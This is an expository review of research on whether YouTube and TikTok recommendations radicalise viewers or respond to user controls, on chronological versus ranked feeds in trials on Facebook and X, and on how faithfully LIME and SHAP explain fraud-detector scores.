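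On Tufekci's account, recommendations also become more extreme the longer someone follows them. If so, the rule-following bots would have caught up with the control bot and passed it, but the gap showed no trend over the 60 videos. Results were similar for far-left histories, and for the 17 heaviest far-right histories when the bots also subscribed to the viewers' favourite channels.

In the earlier panel, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more of them later. The bot experiment suggests that these viewers' interests had changed, because after most such bursts the real viewers' choices were even further to the right of the recommendations than usual. There was little evidence that YouTube had overreacted to the bursts.

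In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the "forgetting time", which is how long recommendations continue to reflect an interest that the viewer has dropped. Each bot copied one of 44 far-right viewing histories for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist viewer's, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

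### How far the result reaches

The control bot copied real viewers who had recommendations on their screens, so it does not show what people would watch on a YouTube without recommendations. Suppose 2 of the 20 videos in a sidebar are far-right, and someone always clicks on one of those two. A bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video only 10% of the time. The preference will be large and positive, and the recommender will look like a moderating influence, even though it recommended every far-right video the person watched. The experiment is good evidence against Tufekci's account, in which recommendations carry passive viewers to the extremes, but much weaker evidence about people who choose the extreme videos from those recommended.

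The experiment also tested a later version of YouTube than the one Tufekci used. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that people then spent 50% less time on borderline videos and harmful misinformation reached through recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that the earlier recommender may have behaved differently, and outsiders can't recreate it. Their viewing histories came only from desktop computers in the United States, so viewing on phones may differ. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

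Another weakness is that the team scored videos by channel. An extreme video on a moderate channel counted as moderate, so the scores would not show any tendency to recommend such videos. The team left the roughly 20% of videos without a score out of the main analysis, but repeated it with estimated scores as a check.

An average can also hide rare cases. If recommendations moved 99 viewers in 100 slightly towards the centre and one sharply to the right, the average would still show moderation. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, so 1% of them would be more than 2.5 million people. Choosing so many far-right histories reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the most vulnerable viewers may not be the ones who already watch the most far-right videos.

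Bots also have no opinions to change, so they can't come to like recommended videos and seek out more, as a person who keeps watching them might. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested part of this possibility with almost 9,000 people on a website that resembled YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, two took each side.

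The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The fourth experiment, which compared video sequences that grew more extreme with ones that stayed constant, also found no substantial effect. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups. Trials that alter real users' feeds, as researchers have done on X and Facebook, are better suited to studying longer exposure.

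### Audits that found biased recommendations

The audit by Haroon and colleagues seems to contradict the results from the counterfactual bots. Each of the audit's bots watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos with one political leaning, then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. The first recommendation on the homepage matched the bot's leaning 58% of the time for very-left bots and 65.5% for very-right ones. The share of "up next" recommendations from channels the team classed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the bots encountered at least one such recommendation.

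Much of this is compatible with the later experiment. Recommendations can lean right and still be less right-wing than the videos the viewer would have chosen. In this audit, the recommendations were less one-sided than the videos used to train the bots. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that the recommender is responsible only for partisanship beyond what a matched viewer would have chosen. Haroon and colleagues accept that their bots always followed recommendations, so the audit shows what would happen if people did the same.

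The two teams also measured different things. Average partisanship can stay nearly constant while the share of conspiratorial channels grows. In the audit, the average leaning of the videos that matched the very-right bots' politics rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. The partisan scores in the counterfactual experiment therefore do not refute the increase in problematic channels. However, that increase depends on a broad definition of "problematic", which covers socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white nationalist and QAnon ones.

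Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to show how the findings of audits and panels could both be right. The simulation had 600 users with different tastes and a recommender that suggested what similar users had consumed. When a user started with one far-right item and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users followed their own tastes, they consumed extreme items less often on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue.

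The explanation is that extreme items appeal to few people, so most users ignore them. An obscure but harmless interest, such as Japanese carpentry, could produce the same pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, not a realistic model of YouTube, and did not explore how other settings would change the results.

Audits also disagree about the direction of the bias. Haroon and colleagues found signs that YouTube favours the right, whereas Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, concluded that it favours the left, using artificial users with six political profiles. More recent studies don't always include a matched viewer either. Figeac (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied YouTube's French news section using bots with no viewing history. Such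 bots show what YouTube offers a newcomer, but not how its recommendations compare with what an established viewer would choose.

### Can users steer a feed?

Researchers call users' informal explanations of how a feed works "folk theories". According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), TikTok users often assume that engagement, posting time and the number of hashtags influence what the recommender promotes. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) found that people attributed recommendations to their watch history, their subscriptions, the time and place of viewing, and psychological experts. People act on these theories, for instance by liking videos to "train" the feed.

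Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, tested the common theory that liking a video immediately brings more videos like it. They used TikTok histories donated by 100 users, 66 of whom supplied usable lists of likes. To measure how different two videos were, they used software to represent the pictures and sound of each as numbers. The ten videos after a like were, on average, 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before it, whereas the theory implies they should have been closer. In one example from the study, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and either was about 58 units from a video of a musical event.

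Likes could still have an effect. People may be more inclined to press "like" during a run of similar videos that would have ended anyway. TikTok also loads videos in batches, typically of 5 to 11 in the browser version, so it had probably chosen some of the next ten before the user pressed "like".

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* used copied accounts to test a different theory, that TikTok's "Not Interested" button doesn't work. To check first that the copying worked, the researchers gave one account a history of watching cooking videos, copied that history to four new accounts, and compared their feeds with those of the original and three blank accounts. The copies' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and had far more cooking videos than the blank accounts' feeds.

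The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through its feed, watching videos on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

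For the second phase, the team made four copies of the account. Two skipped every video, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In the third phase, one account from each pair continued as before and the other resumed watching the topic. The team concluded that the topic had returned if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of it than the other account in its pair.

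In a preliminary test, cooking videos filled 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. Skipping and using the button also reduced the topic's presence in the main experiment, but the button was not always more effective.

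| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore works, at least when someone uses it consistently. The comparison may understate its effect, because those accounts watched each video before rejecting it, and watching a video normally leads YouTube to recommend more like it.

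The return of a topic is harder to interpret. The accounts had started watching it again, so a recommender that responds to what people watch should show them more of it. That is still a problem for someone trying to avoid gambling videos, because a lapse may bring them back. The topic returned less often after the button than after skipping, but this may be partly because the accounts that used the button had fewer videos on the topic left to watch. Each comparison in the third phase also involved only two accounts, and the statistical test treated their videos as independent. Some of the apparent returns may therefore be ordinary variation between identical accounts.

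Users who complain about the button may still be right despite these results. In the preliminary test, 4.75% of a 200-video feed was still nine or ten cooking videos, which could disappoint someone who had rejected every previous one. The button is also easy to miss, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. The test accounts, however, used it on every video they identified as on the topic, and they never liked, shared or followed anything that might have sent a conflicting signal.

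## Switching a feed algorithm on and off at X and Facebook

The counterfactual bots measured what YouTube recommended, but they could not show whether recommendations change people's political opinions. Testing that requires altering real people's feeds, which researchers did on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. Both trials randomly assigned people to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. On Facebook and Instagram, replacing the ranked feed had no detectable effect on opinions. On X, the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from a difference in which feed people were using before the trials.

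### The 2020 election trials

Meta and academics at American universities collaborated on the Facebook and Instagram trials. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

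Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the trial of the chronological feed. In August 2020 the team placed invitations at the top of people's feeds, asking American adults to complete five surveys and share data about their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed and the rest kept the ranked one. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to a companion trial on Facebook agreed to take part, and volunteers who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user. The team weighted the results by characteristics such as predicted ideology and number of friends to estimate the effect on users in general.

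The chronological feed greatly changed what people did and saw. Its users spent about a fifth less time on the platform than the group with the ranked feed, though still 37% more than the average user. On Facebook, political content increased by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. Yet over three months the groups did not differ significantly in how polarised they were on issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation), what they knew about politics or whether they voted.

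Two companion trials on Facebook had similar results. In one, removing reshared posts did not significantly affect political attitudes. In the other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes.

The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, or that the platforms had already been around for too long. Participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so ranking could influence which posts they shared with people who had chronological feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* notes that users may also learn to produce whatever the algorithm rewards,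 which then appears in chronological feeds too.

### The dispute over emergency measures

In September 2024, Science published a letter about the trial by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the trial to limit false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" measures altered the comparison feed, and the published study did not report them.

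Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. In the trial, untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase, but measured against the chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain much of it.

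The ranked feed had about 59% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the trial, the figure without them would have been 0.59 / 0.76, or about 78%. The ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content, but 22% less instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently and the trial began almost six weeks before the election. A surge in election misinformation could also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

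Outsiders know little about when the measures applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, that covers 12 of the 63 measures. Facebook stopped demoting posts that matched keywords for voter fraud on 30 November. It withdrew some of its measures against probable hate speech and incitement in early December, then restored both kinds after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. At least some of the measures therefore applied during only part of the trial.

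The trial's researchers stood by their methods and results, and said they had already cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper warned that a different ranking system might give different results. The reply is reasonable for the findings on attitudes, because random assignment still allowed a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the ranked feed Facebook ran that autumn. It is a weaker defense of the finding about misinformation, which many readers took to describe Facebook's ordinary feed.

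### The X experiment

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the trial in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's cooperation. They could because X let users choose between a chronological "Following" tab and a "For you" tab, which ranks posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on an assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after.

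Before the trial, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% used the ranked one. The researchers assigned everyone to one of the two feeds with equal probability, so about half of each group had to switch. Within each group, they could compare people who switched with people who stayed. This let them measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

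| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
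| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Testing many survey questions can produce a few significant results by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved it 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the switching-off experiment had three times as many participants. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

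### Why switching off might change so little

To find a reason, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what people saw and whom they followed. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feeds and 21.5% in the chronological ones, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

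The researchers also recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, while people who switched it off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on.

The researchers propose that the ranked feed introduces people to activists, whom some then follow. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows, so the activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. The recorded feeds fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed ended up 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who had left it off.

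The same explanation might account for an older finding that deactivating people's Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as the ranking, whereas switching to a chronological feed removes only the ranking.

Random assignment supports only part of this explanation. The researchers randomly chose who switched within each starting group, so there is direct evidence that turning the algorithm on changed both opinions and follows. But they did not assign anyone to follow activists. The results would be the same whether the newly followed accounts changed people's opinions or the feed changed their opinions first and made activists more appealing.

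The experiment also did not randomize which feed people started on. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and on average they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the difference between switching on and switching off remained. They accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could both lead people to choose the chronological feed and make them react differently to the ranked one.

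No group switched the algorithm on and then off again, either. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, states that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed", but this is inferred from people who were already on the ranked feed before the trial. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for people using the chronological feed, return a random half of them to their old feed after seven weeks, and survey everyone again later.

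### Adding a cause and removing it

The X trial measured two effects that are easy to confuse. Writing "off→on" for people who started without the algorithm and then received it, they are

effect of adding = outcome(off→on) − outcome(off→off)

effect of removing = outcome(on→off) − outcome(on→on)

If only the current feed mattered, people on the same feed would respond alike whichever feed they started on, and removing the algorithm would undo the effect of adding it. If exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects, such as a longer list of followed accounts, adding it can have a large effect even if removing it has none. The table gives the share of people in each group who called the Trump investigations unacceptable.

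| Feed before the trial | Chronological feed during the trial | Ranked feed during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Ranked | 22.4% | 23.4% |

The people who never left the chronological feed have the lowest figure. The pattern is clearer for Zelensky, whom 33% of that group did not view positively, compared with 40% or 41% in the other three groups. A lasting influence from the ranked feed would produce this pattern, because people who had used that feed would give similar answers whether or not they still used it. But the people in the two rows had chosen different feeds, so part of the resemblance could be coincidence.

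The Facebook trial supplies only the bottom row, since its participants were already using the ranked feed when the trial began. Its result is therefore compatible with the one on X. A null result from removing a cause does not show that the cause never had an effect, though the trial would also have come out the same way if Facebook's algorithm had never changed anyone's politics. The trials also took place three years apart, on different platforms with different owners.

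Removing the right content from a feed can still change attitudes. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the summer of the 2024 election to change how much hostile and antidemocratic political content they saw. Participants' feelings towards the opposing party shifted within days, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. Switching to a chronological feed is a much less targeted intervention. On Facebook it increased untrustworthy content and reduced incivility, which could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions.

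Trials on individuals can also miss effects on the platform as a whole, because almost everyone else keeps the old feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how a chronological feed would affect a whole online debate and found that it consistently reduced segregation between groups. Because this estimate is counterfactual, it is weaker evidence than a trial, but it concerns an outcome that surveys of individuals do not measure.

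### How far the X result extends

Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed they had been assigned, whether or not they used it. About 85% of participants said they kept to it always or most of the time. The researchers could check this directly for participants with the browser extension, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. Estimates for the people who said they complied were very similar to the main estimates. About 18% of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second, and people who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out. The researchers calculated how much dropout could have biased the results and concluded that it did not explain the findings.

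Participants reported their own opinions and knew which feed they were using, although they did not know what the researchers expected to find. The lists of followed accounts are less vulnerable to this problem because they record behaviour, but they cover slightly less than half of the sample, since people could decline to share their account names.

The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The participants were also active users in the United States, so the effects may be smaller for people who rarely open X and could go in another direction in other countries. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests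 that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this period happened to be more conservative. Posts in the ranked feeds did average 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the unranked feeds. But the trial switched the whole algorithm on or off, so it can't show whether the algorithm promotes posts because they are popular or because they are conservative.

An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tendency predates the 2023 feed. X has continued to change its ranking since 2023. In July 2026 it began giving more prominence to replies from people a user follows (Moon, *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow*, 2026). The same month, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026), it fixed a fault that may have filled the main feed with posts from accounts people did not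 follow. If unfamiliar activists now appear less often, fewer people will start following them, and the effect on opinions could be smaller than in 2023. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it.

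## Fraud-score explanations tested on models with a known formula

The researchers who studied YouTube, TikTok and X could change what accounts did, but they never had the complete ranking formula. Researchers can run a stricter known-answer test on fraud detectors, because they can write the scoring formula themselves and calculate how much each input adds to a given score. They have mostly tested LIME and SHAP, the two most common feature-attribution methods. SHAP has matched known formulas far better than LIME, though part of the gap comes from how researchers defined the right answer.

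### How LIME and SHAP score inputs

Both methods run altered copies of a case through the detector, as Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, explain. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the detector with a simple formula that only has to work near one case. Suppose a transfer scores 0.9. LIME makes many copies of it and, in each copy, replaces a random selection of inputs with reference values, such as the averages in the training data. It then fits a weighted sum to the detector's scores for the copies, and copies that resemble the original count for more. In a common version, it chooses a constant b and weights w₁, w₂ and so on to minimise

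Σ closeness × (detector's score − b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − …)²

where the sum runs over the copies and the x's are each copy's input values. The weights are the explanation. A large positive weight on the amount means that, near this transfer, larger amounts raise the score.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the detector's output is the winnings. SHAP starts with every input missing and restores them one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which inputs are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The score of input i is

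φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, S ranges over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the detector's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output.

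With 24 inputs there are almost 17 million sets, so the software usually estimates the scores. Kernel SHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approximate the Shapley formula. TreeSHAP calculates exact scores quickly for models built from decision trees. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP as close to a default choice for explaining tree-based fraud models.

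The formula leaves one thing open. Most detectors can't run with an input missing, so the software has to put something in its place.

### One transfer, two sets of scores

Suppose a detector receives two inputs. Country is 1 for a foreign transfer and 0 for a domestic one, and currency is 1 for foreign money and 0 for domestic. Half of the transfers are foreign. Foreign transfers always use foreign currency and domestic transfers always use domestic currency, so the two inputs are always equal. The detector outputs the country value and ignores the currency. An analyst asks why a foreign transfer in foreign currency, (1,1), scored 1 when the average score is 0.5.

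One way to fill in a missing input is to draw its value from the records at random, regardless of the known inputs. Another is to use the correlations in the data, so that a known foreign currency implies a foreign country.

| Inputs known | Average output, filling in independently | Average output, filling in from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Country only | 1 | 1 |
| Currency only | 0.5 | 1 |
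| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, restoring the country adds 0.5 in either order and restoring the currency adds nothing, so the country scores 0.5 and the currency scores 0. With correlated filling, whichever input is restored first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.25, so the currency gets half the credit even though the detector never uses it.

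Both calculations are correct. Independent filling shows what the formula does with each input, which a developer wants to know before changing the detector. Correlated filling shows how much someone can learn about the output from each input. This is useful to a person who wants to predict the score from partial information, for whom the currency is exactly as useful as the country.

Independent filling creates transfers that never occur, such as a domestic one in foreign currency. The simple formula handles these correctly, but a detector trained on real records may not. Correlated filling avoids impossible records but can't separate inputs that always vary together, which was also the problem with the foreign transfers made at night. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* notes that correlated transaction features can "distort" Shapley scores, but whether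 0.25 is a distortion depends on which of the two questions the analyst asked.

### Formulas whose parts add up

A formula is additive if its output is a sum of separate terms, so that anyone can work out what each term contributed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 such formulas at random. One of them might be

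x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

with x₂ and x₃ available as inputs but unused. LIME and SHAP score inputs singly, so they give no separate score to a term like x₄/x₁, which needs two inputs. The researchers therefore added together the scores of inputs that shared a term and compared the total with what those terms really contributed.

They also trained additive models on real data, including FICO's records of credit applicants and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. Some models summed smooth curves, and others summed the outputs of small neural networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explained and the true contributions, which is 0 when the two are in the same proportions and 1 when they have nothing in common. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that uses correlations between inputs to fill in missing ones. The researchers did not run it on data with categorical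 inputs.

| Data | Parts of the model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network for images | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

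SHAP also came closest on the random formulas, but every method's error grew as the formulas had more inputs, more shared terms, and terms that combined more inputs. LIME failed to explain many of the formulas. The ones it did explain were simpler, so its averages look better than they should.

SHAP had a large advantage in this test. If no terms share inputs, restoring an input in any order changes the output by that input's term minus the term's average. The researchers added the average back before comparing, so an exact calculation with independent filling would match the true values. Where terms do share inputs, the researchers compared only the group's total, which doesn't test how SHAP divides credit within the group. SHAP's small errors therefore probably come from estimating the scores on a sample, and its success shows little more than that the software carries out the intended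 calculation.

LIME's failures need a similar qualification. The researchers calculated each input's contribution by multiplying LIME's weight for that input by the input's value. If a term is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9. The slope at that point is 6, so LIME could estimate the slope exactly and still fail the test, because the calculated contribution would be 6 × 3 = 18.

The researchers were surprised that SHAPR did not do better than SHAP. Part of its error may arise because it uses correlations between inputs to fill in missing values, while the test compares its output with each input's contribution in the formula. In the transfer example, the true contributions are 1 from the country and 0 from the currency. After the averages are added back, correlated filling gives 0.75 and 0.25, a cosine distance of about 0.05 from the truth, even when calculated exactly.

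Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They point out that ordinary neural networks combine inputs in more complicated ways than these formulas do, so we should not expect a method that does badly on the formulas to do well on neural networks. Doing well on the formulas is much weaker evidence about how a method will do on neural networks, because the formulas' additive structure makes the true answer available and also makes it easy for SHAP to find.

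They also tested the common shortcut of judging an explanation by how accurately the sum of its scores predicts the model's output. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the correctness of the scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the real datasets and models. The sum can be right even when individual scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel out.

### A detector with weights set by hand

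Many companies have too few confirmed frauds to train a detector on. They can instead use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary records and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual records badly, so the size of the error serves as the suspicion score.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, built autoencoders by setting every weight to 1, −1 or 0. Their artificial data had a million records with six inputs each. Four inputs were random numbers and the other two were sums, x₅ = x₁ + x₂ and x₆ = x₃ + x₄. They then replaced one of the sums with a random number in 5,000 records.

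If x₁ is 0.35 and x₂ is 0.24, the network reconstructs x₅ as 0.59, whatever x₅ value the record contains. If the recorded value is 0.90, the error is 0.31. The right explanation of that error involves only x₁, x₂ and x₅. The team also built networks that rearranged the sum, for example to reconstruct x₁ from x₅ and x₂, and expected the explanation to involve the same three inputs each time.

Kernel SHAP picked out exactly the expected inputs for all but seven of the 5,000 records, and it missed one input in each of those seven. The cause was the background set, the sample of records from which SHAP takes its replacement values. When the team enlarged this set, all 5,000 explanations were correct.

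In this network, the SHAP score of x₁ is its value minus its average in the background set. If the value is close to that average, the score is close to zero, even though the network relies completely on x₁. This may explain the seven misses. A fraud analyst who sees a score of zero beside the amount can conclude that the amount did not move this transfer's fraud score away from the average, but not that the detector ignored the amount.

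In a harder version, the team let the network learn its own weights from records with 22 yes-or-no inputs, two of which followed from others by the logical rules AND and OR. Again, every explanation contained the expected inputs. But the team knew only the rule behind the data and had to assume the network had learned it. Both versions also checked only which inputs appeared in the explanations, so SHAP could have passed even if the sizes of its scores were badly wrong.

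### Fraud committed on purpose

Real company data rarely includes a reliable record of who committed fraud and how. In *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection*, Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues (2022) used a business game to create data with known frauds. Five participants ran a simulated manufacturer on a real enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software in which companies record their orders, stock and payments. One of the five was assigned to defraud the company. An auditing expert taught this player 12 schemes, and the rules allowed two frauds per simulated month.

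In one scheme, the fraudster raised a purchase price in return for a later kickback from the supplier. In another, the fraudster stole good materials and recorded them as scrap to hide the theft. The team added honest scrap and discounts to some of the runs so a detector could not catch the fraudster just by flagging every scrap entry. Experts then went through the fraudulent accounting records and marked the entries that pointed to the fraud.

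In the 2023 study, Tritscher, Krause and Hotho trained an autoencoder on 32,337 ordinary records from the game and explained its scores for 86 fraudulent records. They rated each explanation from 0 to 100 by how well it ranked the marked entries above the unmarked ones. A random ranking should get about 50.

| Explanation | Source of the replacement values | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
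| Random numbers multiplied by the inputs | – | 52.3 |
| LIME | Averages | 75.7 |
| SHAP | The most similar ordinary record | 56.0 |
| SHAP | Averages | 74.4 |
| SHAP | Zeros | 82.1 |
| SHAP | Values chosen to make the detector see a normal record | 88.6 |

Every row used the same detector and the same frauds. Changing only the replacement values moved SHAP from barely better than random to the best result in the table, a much larger difference than the one between SHAP and LIME. (Random numbers alone scored 22.7, oddly far below 50, so the multiplied version is the safer baseline.) The sample is also smaller than it appears, because one fraud can produce several accounting records, and the published counts suggest that the 86 records came from only about 11 separate frauds.

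More seriously, these researchers knew how the fraud was done, whereas Antwarg and colleagues knew what their hand-built network did. If the fraudster copies an old order by hand and raises the price, the experts mark the price, but the detector may have flagged the record because manual orders look different from automatic ones. A faithful explanation would then get a low score, as with other artificial datasets.

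Tritscher and colleagues were aware of this, so they chose a detector that caught fraud well, because with a poor one a mismatch could come from the detector. They also rejected the detector with the best results because earlier work had found its decisions erratic. These precautions make it more likely that the detector relied on the marked entries, but they can't prove it. A detector could catch every fraud by using only two entries out of ten, or by using none that an auditor would mention.

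The 88.6 came from a technique that searches for replacement values the detector treats as normal. When the researchers tried it on photographs of damaged wire mesh, the damage was still plainly visible in the resulting pictures, but the detector treated them as normal. The technique had found blind spots in the detector. Something similar could have happened with the accounting records, where nobody can spot it by eye. If so, the explanation that agreed most closely with the auditors would not be the most faithful one.

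Later work from the same university also uses simulated fraud. University of Würzburg's *Our Paper "Data Generation for Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection" was accepted* (2024) describes a simulation in which software agents run the company, which produces frauds along with their explanations without expensive experts. The researchers used it to separate good explanation methods from bad ones on two datasets. Another Würzburg abstract reports consistently strong results for SHAP when a generative model, of the kind that fills gaps in pictures, supplies the missing entries. Realistic replacements should reduce the problem of impossible records, but because they follow correlations between inputs, they also move SHAP towards crediting inputs that the detector doesn't use.

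### Can one right answer suit two different models?

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object to judging explanations against an ideal answer at all. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make nearly the same predictions in different ways. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue that judging against an ideal answer rewards explanations for being the same across models, when someone choosing between the models needs to see how they differ.

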